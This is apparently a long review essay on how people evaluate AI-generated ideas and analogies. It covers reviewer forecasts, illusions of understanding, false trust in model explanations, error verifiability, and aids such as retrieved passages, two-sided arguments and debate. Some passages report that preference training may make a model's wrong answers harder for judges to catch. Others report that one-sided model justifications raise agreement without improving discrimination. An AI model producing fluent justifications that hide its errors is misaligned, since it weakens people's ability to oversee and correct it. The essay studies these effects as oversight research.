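Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. On the reviewers' scale for effectiveness, 6 means a noticeable improvement over existing methods in some settings, and 3 means mostly no improvement. The reviewers had therefore expected the model's ideas to work fairly well, but on average they barely worked. Afterwards, the experts' ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 ideas, these differences could be due to chance.

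Reviewers correctly predicted that the experts' ideas would average 4.8 for effectiveness, but they couldn't tell which of those ideas would do well. The correlation between their scores before and after was 0.02. They were too optimistic about the model's ideas and also ranked them poorly, with a correlation of 0.17. For excitement, the correlation was −0.32, so the model's ideas that seemed more exciting at first tended to score lower later. These correlations are imprecise because they come from 19 expert ideas and 24 model ideas. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54.

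Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why the scores had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and scored the idea accordingly. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards, nearly all reviewers considered how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked. One of the model's ideas relied on test material that didn't exist, so the researcher carrying it out had to drop that part.

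The researchers who ran the experiments also replaced human evaluation with cheaper automatic evaluation in six of the model's ideas. This may have lowered those ideas' scores, but the main result was the same when they were excluded.

These reviewers mostly knew the topic and were judging ideas from their own field. Someone judging a cross-domain analogy has to make the same kind of forecast with less relevant knowledge, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. Prompting methods may be unusually hard to predict, though, and ideas for drugs or bridges could be easier because theory rules out more of the bad ones. The later scores are also opinions, although the reviewers based them on results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a current one might have better ideas, but that would raise the average result without making reviewers better at ranking the ideas.

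### Testing a transfer instead of rating it

Advance ratings seem to predict other people's opinions better than they predict results. Two groups of raters will largely agree on which product ideas look original or feasible, but it is much harder to rate how well an idea will work. If the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness is 0.17, the best-rated of ten ideas will on average be only about a quarter of a standard deviation better than one chosen at random. With perfect ratings, it would be about one and a half standard deviations better.

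Predictions from past results may eventually do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas would perform better. It also notes that few people have explored ways to check ideas for more than surface plausibility. Pairs of fields that nobody has combined would be hard for this approach too, since there are no past results to learn from.

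A test in the target domain can be far more informative than a rating. Suppose 30 of 100 transfers are sound, and a test passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Then 27 sound and 7 unsound transfers will pass, so 79% of those that pass will be sound.

Such tests can be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea, before computing costs. The procedure used by Shen and colleagues generates analogies for about two cents per problem, so the price of one test would cover more than 100,000 problems. Coding agents make testing much cheaper when the data and the methods to beat already exist, as they did for the four implementations. They can't do much for an idea that needs a new laboratory experiment or a clinical trial.

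A test can replace knowledge of an analogy's source field only if the user can observe what the method is meant to predict. Laboratories had already measured the activity of each DNA-like chain, so the researchers could hide some of the measurements, predict them, and count the errors. Knowing more about chess wouldn't have changed the error count.

The brain problem is different because nobody can directly observe how much one side influences the other. The borrowed method and the published one gave similar answers, but both may be wrong for the same reason. For example, if a third region drives both sides, both methods could report an influence that doesn't exist. Causal-discovery methods of this kind generally assume that the data include every common cause. Someone who knew the method would ask about this, but a neuroscientist who saw only the correlation of 0.729 might not. Shen and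 colleagues also compared both methods with the mouse's behaviour, which anyone can observe. But the confidence intervals for both correlations included zero, so this test couldn't settle whether the methods were right.

The test also has to cover the conditions in which people will use the method. The mixture model did well on types of cell it wasn't trained on, but that is only weak evidence that it would do well on new chemicals. Knowledge of the source field helps because it suggests where the method is likely to fail. A user without that knowledge can run more varied tests and rely on the method only under the conditions tested. If a failure could harm a patient, users also have to test the method on stored data or in the laboratory before they use it.

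Failed tests are harder to interpret than successful ones. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that carrying out an idea tests the skill of whoever implements it as well as the idea. An outsider to the source field is more likely to implement a borrowed method badly and then blame the analogy. Someone who tested the mixture model alone, and looked only at how well it predicted the average response, would have rejected it, because it did much worse than the existing model. It gave the best result of the four once the researchers used the existing model to predict the average and the mixture model only for the variation around it.

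## Experiments on how analogies and explanations affect a reader's confidence

Until someone tests a borrowed idea, its user has to rely on how well they think they understand it. A pharmacologist who feels sure about the groundwater proposal may never ask a hydrogeologist. Psychologists have studied whether analogies distort readers' sense of how well they understand, mostly by giving students science texts with and without them. The analogies were ordinary teaching examples, so these experiments measure whether readers know how much they have understood, not whether they would notice a false analogy.

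### Science texts with and without analogies

Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018), in *When Analogies Harm*, ran three experiments with psychology students in Chicago, most of whom probably knew little about the topics. In the first, 83 students read five texts of about 550 words each, on topics such as vision and the circulation of the blood. Some students read versions with about 190 extra words of analogy, such as comparing the eye to a camera or the blood vessels to a city's plumbing. After each text, the students predicted how many of five questions about it they would get right, and at the end they took all the tests. The questions were about how things work, and students had to infer some of the answers.

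The main measure was relative accuracy, the correlation between each student's predictions and scores across the topics. It measures how well students could tell which topics they understood better, but not whether their predictions were too high or too low overall. The correlation is 1 for a student who knows exactly which topics they understood best, and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to their results. Earlier studies with plain texts had found averages of about 0.27.

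The students also described how they had made their predictions. About 60% relied on what the researchers call superficial cues, such as the text's length, their interest in it, or how much they expected to remember. The others judged whether they had understood how the process works. One wrote, "I mentally tried to explain the main ideas."

The second experiment, with 98 students and six texts, used better analogies. The researchers dropped the comparison of the atom to the solar system, the only one that hadn't seemed to help understanding. They spread each of the others through the text instead of giving it in one block, and they added a practice test.

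| | Superficial cues, no analogies | Superficial cues, analogies | Cues from understanding, no analogies | Cues from understanding, analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: predicted score (of 5) | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 | 3.05 |
| Experiment 1: actual score | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Experiment 1: relative accuracy | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: predicted score (of 5) | 2.50 | 2.79 | 2.91 | 2.71 |
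| Experiment 2: actual score | 2.26 | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.58 |
| Experiment 2: relative accuracy | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Analogies did not reliably raise students' predictions in either experiment. In the second experiment, they raised actual scores by about a third of a question. But students who used superficial cues could no longer tell which topics they had understood when the texts contained analogies. The effect of analogies depended on the type of cue to about the same extent in both experiments (a partial eta squared of 0.06, usually considered a medium effect).

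Wiley and colleagues point out that a negative correlation means students did worst on the topics they thought they knew best, so they would probably revise the wrong ones. Neither average correlation is clearly below zero on its own, so it is safer to say that these students' predictions were unrelated to their scores than that the two were negatively related.

People who try to explain a text to themselves may also differ from other readers in ability or effort. The third experiment therefore assigned 100 students at random to two sets of instructions. Half were to ask themselves whether they could explain the process to a friend, and half were to consider how easy, interesting or familiar the text seemed. Relative accuracy averaged 0.34 in the first group and 0.06 in the second (partial eta squared 0.14). The difference was in the same direction with two other ways of calculating accuracy,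 but in those cases it could have been due to chance. The first group also learned more about what would be on the test. Every text contained analogies, so the result doesn't show that the instructions would help less with texts without them.

There is less detail on the first study in this series, *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (Wiley and Jaeger, 2015). One bibliography describes it as a study of sixth-grade pupils learning about climate change, in which graphs and analogies may have made the pupils worse at judging their own understanding. A later paper from the same group adds that the analogies did not generally make readers think they understood more, and that readers were overconfident mostly because the analogies reduced their actual understanding.

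### Mistaking a familiar source for an understood target

The researchers think that readers mistake their familiarity with the source for an understanding of the target. For example, a student who knows a lot about cameras and little about plumbing may feel surer about the eye after reading that it works like a camera than about the circulation after reading that it works like plumbing, even if they learned equally little about each. This would also explain why analogies made the ranking of topics less accurate without raising the average prediction, since the source of a given analogy is more familiar to some students than to others.

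In *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) asked 76 students how familiar they were with the everyday objects and events in 28 geology textbook analogies, such as blankets and floating ice cubes. The students then read a sentence about each geological concept, with the analogy for half of them and without it for the rest. They rated their familiarity with the concept, and how well they expected to understand a short text about it, on scales from 1 to 5.

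The analogies raised average familiarity with the concepts from 2.03 to 2.90 and expected understanding from 2.62 to 3.24. These are large effects. The paper reports them as 0.77 standard deviations for familiarity and 1.02 for expected understanding, but its means and standard deviations imply that these two figures are swapped.

Students who knew the everyday objects better expected to understand more, with a correlation of 0.53 when the sentence included the analogy and 0.25 when it didn't. The stronger correlation with the analogy fits the explanation, but each group had fewer than 40 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody took a test, so the study can't show whether the higher expectations were mistaken.

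In the group's 2025 follow-up, *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley first had 61 students rate their likely understanding of 37 short statements, with or without analogies. One statement was that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock, "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing". Students who saw the analogies gave an average rating of 3.45 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the others, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. No statement had a lower average rating with its analogy, although the analogies made the sentences longer and harder to read.

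The researchers then put the same statements back into textbook passages of 900 to 1,100 words and gave six passages to each of 54 other students. This time the analogies didn't change the students' predicted scores. They didn't change actual scores overall either, though scores were about half a standard deviation lower with analogies on two of the six topics. Students in both groups overestimated their scores, by an average of 1.19 questions out of five. Analogies clearly increased this overconfidence on one topic, weathering, but one such result among six topics isn't surprising.

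A long passage may give readers enough other evidence about their understanding to outweigh the familiar comparison. Its length may also tire them, since students made lower predictions for longer texts. A chatbot's summary of a cross-domain analogy is often only a few sentences long, so it may be closer to the short statements, where analogies did raise confidence. Griffin and colleagues similarly worry that students who skim may stop reading once they feel they have understood a key sentence.

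### When elaborated analogies help

Griffin and colleagues cite a survey of 874 analogies in introductory geology materials. For 81% of them, the materials did not say which part of the everyday object corresponded to which part of the geology, so readers had to work that out themselves.

The second 2018 experiment used improved texts that developed their analogies more fully. One text compared the trade winds to air escaping from a balloon. It explained that air leaves the balloon because the pressure is higher inside, and later described the escaping air pushing a sheet of paper, as the wind pushes the surface of the sea. Each part of the balloon analogy came next to the part of the weather it was meant to explain. Scores went up, but students who relied on superficial cues were still poor at telling which topics they had understood. An analogy can therefore improve someone's understanding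 and still mislead them about where that understanding is weak.

Gray and Holyoak (2021) write that to learn from an analogy, a reader has to understand why the source behaves as it does before applying this to the target. A poster by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, *Reading analogies can lead to illusions of understanding in Geoscience*, gives an example. The simple version says that a continental glacier spreads out like honey poured onto a plate. The elaborated version adds that honey is too weak to build up into a column, so it flows outwards from where it lands. Bartha would call this explanation the prior association, and it lets the reader look for the same cause in the ice.

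According to the poster, elaboration with images improved both students' understanding and their judgement of it. The poster also reports that simple analogies inflated judgements of understanding, but the 2025 experiment found no such effect for passages of about the same length. The poster gives no sample sizes, so there is little basis for preferring either result.

Wiley and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which students with weak spatial skills understood the El Niño weather pattern better when an analogy ran through the text, while those with strong spatial skills did better without one. They also mention a suggestion that analogies may hold back readers who already know the subject by giving them a simpler account than they would have worked out themselves. A pharmacologist reading about drug transport could be in that position.

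Explaining an analogy includes saying where it stops working. ECR Hub's *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, which describes the project behind the geology studies, warns that students may become overconfident if nobody tells them these limits. Textbook authors know the subject being explained well enough to point out the limits, but a model may not be able to. If a user asks it to elaborate, it could describe in detail a relation that doesn't hold.

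### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate their understanding even without an analogy. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and toilets, explained step by step how some of them work, and then rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and usually fell further after a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. People were more overconfident about familiar devices and about devices whose parts they could see. Many teaching analogies also use familiar things with visible parts, so Griffin and Wiley expect them to produce the same illusion.

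In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) argue that much of the fall in ratings comes from an ambiguous question. When asked how well they understand a zipper, people may think of what it does, which they know, and give a high rating. Writing the explanation then makes them think about how the teeth lock together. To test this, the researchers had 83 students follow Rozenblit and Keil's procedure with a zipper and an air pump. Some received the original instructions, while others had to rate their knowledge of the physical mechanism from the start.

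The clearer instructions made the fall in ratings substantially smaller (0.60 standard deviations), and the researchers say the fall disappeared for the air pump. The analysis seems to count each student's two devices as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Still, the criticism also applies to some of the analogy studies. A student who expects to "understand" a text about magma may mean only a modest understanding. This is less of a problem in the studies that asked students to predict a test score, and those students were overconfident too.

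In the same experiment, half the students did a task closer to analogy before writing their explanations. They listed things similar to the device and described how they were alike and different. The researchers expected this to draw attention to the mechanism and improve the explanations. Instead, these students' ratings fell 0.45 standard deviations more than the other students' did, and the researchers concluded that comparison had made the illusion worse. But the students gave their first rating before making any comparisons, so comparing could only have changed the later ratings. It may have helped the students by showing them how little they knew.

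Rozenblit and Keil also had participants read an expert's explanation at the end, and ratings went back up, which they took as a sign that participants had understood it. Griffin and colleagues doubt this because their own students overestimated their scores by 24 percentage points just after reading expert explanations. If Griffin and colleagues are right, someone who finds they can't explain how groundwater software works, and then asks a model to explain it, may recover their confidence without understanding much more.

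### Do a model's explanations help readers catch its mistakes?

Studies of model-written explanations usually test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people who had finished high school and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not to solve the problem. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

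One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's long working ("reasoning trace"), a summary of that working, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and arguments for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 100% minus precision.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
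|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them and increase false trust. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limits, so the explanations seem to have helped a little. People who saw the full working accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, and their overall accuracy (60.4%) was the same as that of people who saw arguments on both sides.

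The one-sided argument for the answer comes closest to the researchers' description. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. Among problems that participants said they couldn't solve, false trust was 54.3% with no explanation, 53.6% with the one-sided argument and 43.9% with the full working. A model that proposes an analogy usually argues for it, so the results for the one-sided argument may be the best guide to how an outsider would respond.

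Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the full working helpful. When they rated it as helpful, they had accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated it as unhelpful. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Either way, the fact that a user finds an explanation clear is weak evidence that the answer is right.

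False trust, like precision, depends on how often the model is right, which was half the time here. If the model were right 30% of the time and the acceptance rates for the one-sided argument stayed the same, false trust would be 65%.

*What large language models know and what people think they know*, a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared people's confidence in models' individual answers with the models' own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, users who read the default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, so their confidence was poorly calibrated.

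### Measuring whether errors are easy to spot

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure how much a model's justifications help a reader catch errors. They call the property error verifiability. A rater first judges each answer without a justification, and then a rater judges it with one. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was. The measure is the average, over the four groups, of the share judged correctly once the justification is available:

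v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Random judgements give 0.5, and perfect ones give 1. Each group counts equally, however few answers it contains.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. This table shows how a reader might judge them.

| Group | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers the reader accepted at first | 70 | 70 | 1.0 |
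| Right answers the reader rejected at first | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answers the reader accepted at first | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answers the reader rejected at first | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

The reader caught five of the ten errors before reading the justifications and only three afterwards, even though their correct judgements rose from 75 to 91. The verifiability score is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4, or about 0.63, much closer to guessing than the 91% is. A reader who accepted everything would get 90% right and score 0.5.

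The researchers used the measure to follow two small open models through training. Accuracy rose a great deal, but verifiability hardly changed. Some errors became harder to detect after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. On school mathematics problems, raters who saw the justifications caught 72% of one model's wrong answers that looked right at first before this stage, and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues think the training made all the justifications more fluent and so removed signs that something was wrong. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability.

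Part of that last pattern may arise simply because a strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are probably subtler than a weak model's, however it words them. The raters were language models, not people. In a check with 19 students, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their judgements agreed moderately with the models', which is some reason to trust the model raters. But the check didn't cover the training stages, so the evidence that preference training hides errors from people is indirect.

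Zhu and colleagues found that rewording the justifications to be simpler or better organised did not reliably help, but adding information from outside the original answer did. This finding is relevant to designing aids for people from outside the field.

### Unfamiliar sources

The geology and science-text experiments used analogies written by people, mostly with sources that students knew. The experiments on false trust and error verifiability used explanations of exam and quiz answers. None of these experiments gave readers a model-generated analogy with an unfamiliar source. The biomedical researchers who rated Shen and colleagues' proposals did read such analogies, but nobody measured their confidence or knew which proposals were sound.

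The familiarity results could mean that an unfamiliar source is safer. In the 2024 geology study, most students gave the lowest familiarity rating to using a giant rasp and to adding ballast to a submarine, and students who knew the sources less well expected to understand less. A pharmacologist who has never heard of MT3DMS may likewise be cautious about an analogy to it.

But a source can be partly familiar. Anyone can picture a tank leaking into the ground, but few people outside hydrogeology know what the software assumes about how the water moves. A model will probably describe the tank first. The pharmacologist, unlike the students, also knows the target well and might mistake knowledge of tumours for an understanding of the whole proposal. If so, they would do better to ask whether they could explain how the program calculates a concentration than whether the comparison makes sense.

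## Experiments on aids for judges who lack expertise

A pharmacologist who can't explain how the groundwater program works can still search the web, read the sources, ask for arguments on both sides, or ask the model what might be wrong with its answer. Researchers have tested several of these aids, usually by giving people a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

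An aid improves discrimination only if it widens the gap between two rates:

gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Someone who accepts every answer has a gap of zero, as does someone who accepts half of them at random. Suppose an aid raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 80% and of wrong answers from 40% to 60%. The gap is still 20 points, so people agree with the model more often but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the experiments in this section used analogies, so any conclusion drawn from them about the groundwater proposal is an inference.

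### Searching the web

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use the whole web. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. Each question has four options, so someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would also get 34%.

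Language models have since done far better than either group. On the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and Vals AI has stopped running its *GPQA Diamond* test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. The non-experts' 34% isn't directly comparable because it covers all 448 questions. The Diamond set includes only questions that most of them got wrong, so their score on it was presumably lower.

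An outsider who overruled a current model on one of these questions after half an hour of searching would therefore usually be wrong. But GPQA probably understates how much searching can help someone judge an analogy. Its questions were chosen to be hard to answer by searching, and the non-experts had to find an answer, not check one that came with reasons. A pharmacologist can easily find out whether MT3DMS exists and whether the manual the model cites covers dissolved chemicals.

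Web search is therefore more useful for checking claims about the source field than for deciding whether the method still works despite the differences between the fields, because there may be no page about applying groundwater software to tumours. A judge can't settle that from a model's GPQA score either, because specialists already knew the answers to the GPQA questions.

### Passages and explanations

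Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of supporting information best helps people notice a model's mistakes. They gave 162 members of the public 15 short answers each, such as where a study took place or what it found, that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had produced these by asking the model for plausible errors.

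One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The remaining group saw an explanation of the answer by the model that had produced it. The table gives the reported times and acceptance rates. The last three columns are calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
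|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 98% | 59% | 39 points |

The paragraphs saved time and left the gap unchanged, although people became slightly less willing to accept answers, right or wrong. The explanations saved more time but made people much worse at noticing errors. Overall accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanations, and these differences could be due to chance. Accuracy barely shows the explanations' effect on noticing errors because most of the answers were right, so people who accepted nearly everything still did well. If only 30% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, precision would have been 60% with the article, 65% with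 the paragraphs and 41% with the explanations.

The people who read explanations also didn't notice that they were missing more errors. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, averaging 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. Those who read explanations trusted them no more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they trusted the model that produced the answers more than the other groups did, perhaps because they had accepted so many of its answers.

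The design may exaggerate the harm. The researchers told people that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the same model wrote the explanations, and the researchers had asked it to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. People were therefore reading a mostly one-sided argument that they believed was an independent check. A model that actually checked the answers might have helped them. When a chatbot defends an analogy it has just proposed, the user at least has reason to know that the defense is one-sided.

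The program chose the paragraphs by their similarity to the wording of the answer, a weakness that would matter for analogies. If a pharmacologist searched a groundwater manual using words from the model's proposal, they would find passages about leaks, spreading and removal, which could confirm that these relations hold in the source. They would probably not find the assumption that the contaminant leaves the flow unchanged, because the model never mentioned it. When the answers were lists or summaries, people who had the whole article were significantly more accurate than those who had explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people who had only the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. An analogy is more like a summary than like the name of a place, so reading the source at length may be worthwhile.

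An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection that people had written to fool others. GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained whether the claim was true. The model was right 78% of the time. The participants were split into five groups of 16, and each group saw something different.

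| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 points |

People who saw explanations were right on 35% of the claims that the model got wrong, which means they agreed with the model on the other 65%. They agreed with it on 87% of the claims it got right, so the gap is 22 percentage points. In groups that didn't see the model's verdict, the gap shows how much more often their own verdict matched the model's when the model was right than when it was wrong.

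People were about equally accurate overall with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. Reading an explanation took about a minute, and reading the passages took about two and a half. But the explanations raised accuracy partly by making people more likely to agree with a model that was usually right. The groups were so small that the difference between the 22-point and 33-point gaps could be due to chance. The improvement from the claim alone to the passages is clearer.

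People given both the passages and an explanation took slightly longer than people given only the passages, and they weren't reliably more accurate. Most of those given both said they had relied on the passages. When people who saw only an explanation caught the model's mistakes, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself (41% of cases). Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave non-experts with fewer clues.

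### Arguments for and against

In the two-sided condition, Si and colleagues asked the model to explain why each claim was true and, separately, why it was false. People who read both explanations were right more often than people who read only one when the model's own verdict was wrong (56% vs. 35%), but less often when that verdict was right (73% vs. 87%).

Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 78% of the time, the two-sided group would judge about 69% of claims correctly and the one-sided group about 76%. If it is right 30% of the time, the two-sided group would judge about 61% correctly and the one-sided group about 51%. Two-sided arguments may therefore work better for distant analogies, many of which are probably unsound, than for routine questions that the model nearly always gets right.

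People often had little basis for choosing between the sides. In about 42% of cases, they said they had chosen the argument that seemed stronger. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument for it repeated that ranking, and the argument against it put him fifth. A reader who knows no baseball can't tell which is right, but now knows which fact to look up. Similarly, a pharmacologist might learn from opposing arguments that the groundwater proposal depends on whether MODFLOW can represent leaky capillaries, and could then ask a hydrogeologist.

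### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds and can reply to each other. A judge who knows less than they do decides who is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early results on debate were mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped more when the debaters were better at persuading. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Someone judging an analogy often has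 no text hidden from them. The pharmacologist can read the groundwater manuals, which are public, but can't understand them well.

Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the adviser and both debaters. It had relevant references to cite, and the judges could ask it questions over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

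Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. A single adviser barely changed it, with 61.4% before and 60.0% after. But splitting the sessions by whether the adviser was right shows that the adviser did have an effect.

| Position the adviser defended | Judges agreed beforehand | Judges agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |
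| Gap | 23 points | 21 points |

The adviser therefore persuaded people about equally well whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 50% to 73% overall, and discrimination didn't improve. Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted an adviser who disagreed with them, but the adviser also often changed their minds. When judges started out right and the adviser argued against them, they switched to the wrong answer in 71 of 140 sessions.

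After a debate, judges chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a gap of 40 points, up from 26. Their confidence was also more informative. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser. Always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges' confidence was slightly better than uninformative after debates and worse than uninformative after talking to a single adviser.

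Nearly everyone already had opinions about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). They recruited 507 people across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single adviser again made no reliable difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

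Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs. The number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53 among 92 people, which is statistically significant but weaker evidence than it seems. These people began below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so their accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debate had only made them unsure enough to guess again. The 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy, about 47% to 67%, includes 50%. Their final accuracy also isn't reliably higher than that of people who had a single adviser.

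Other results from the experiment are more encouraging. When the researchers pooled everyone who had read debates and judged them alone or in groups, accuracy was 61% overall but 75% for the 28% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence. A reader who acts only when very sure after a debate may do better than one who acts every time, but would leave most questions open. The accuracy of several people's combined votes, weighted by their confidence, rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing to what people had already gained from reading it. This suggests that members of a research team should read the arguments separately and record their verdicts before they talk.

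The same paper also tested models as judges. Before reading any debate, and without instructions to hold a particular belief, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right statement 93% of the time and GPT-5.2 85% of the time. On these questions, people would have done much better by believing a good model's answer than by judging a debate. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can rely on the model's answer. A new pairing of fields may be such a case, but the experiments used questions with known answers so that the judges' choices could be scored.

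In both studies, one model wrote both sides of each debate. Goldman's account of contending experts suggests why this makes the exchange poor evidence about which side has more knowledge. The debate may still help if one side raises a fact that the other can't explain away. For the groundwater proposal, debate would probably be most useful for the check on differences between the fields, because finding them would help the opponent's case but not that of the model that proposed the analogy. But the judge would not hear about dying cells if neither side brought them up.

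### Critics and a prompt for self-doubt

A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a simpler arrangement in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a weaker judge decides. The tasks were code and logic problems whose answers a program could check, and the judges seem to have been models, not people. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a debate. Removing the rounds in which the two sides replied to each other made no measurable difference.

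The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticisms as claims to check. In two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge. After the critic joined in, the judge's rate of independent checking fell by tens of percentage points, and the judge accepted the criticism as testimony instead of checking it.

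If people behave the same way, an outsider meets the first condition fairly easily, since a current model probably knows more hydrogeology than a pharmacologist does. The second is harder to meet, because a pharmacologist can check a criticism about capillaries but may have to trust one about boundary conditions. An outsider should also ask for the critique in a way that doesn't encourage the critic to defend the proposal, given what happened when Irons and colleagues had a model justify wrong answers.

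The easiest way for a judge to get criticism of a model's answer is to ask the model for it. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, recommends following any answer with the question "Could you be wrong?" The idea comes from research on human decisions. People who considered why their first estimate might be wrong before making a second gained more accuracy from averaging the two than people who simply guessed twice. Hills argues that a model's first answer tends to give the popular view, and that the model may be able to produce objections that it leaves out until someone asks.

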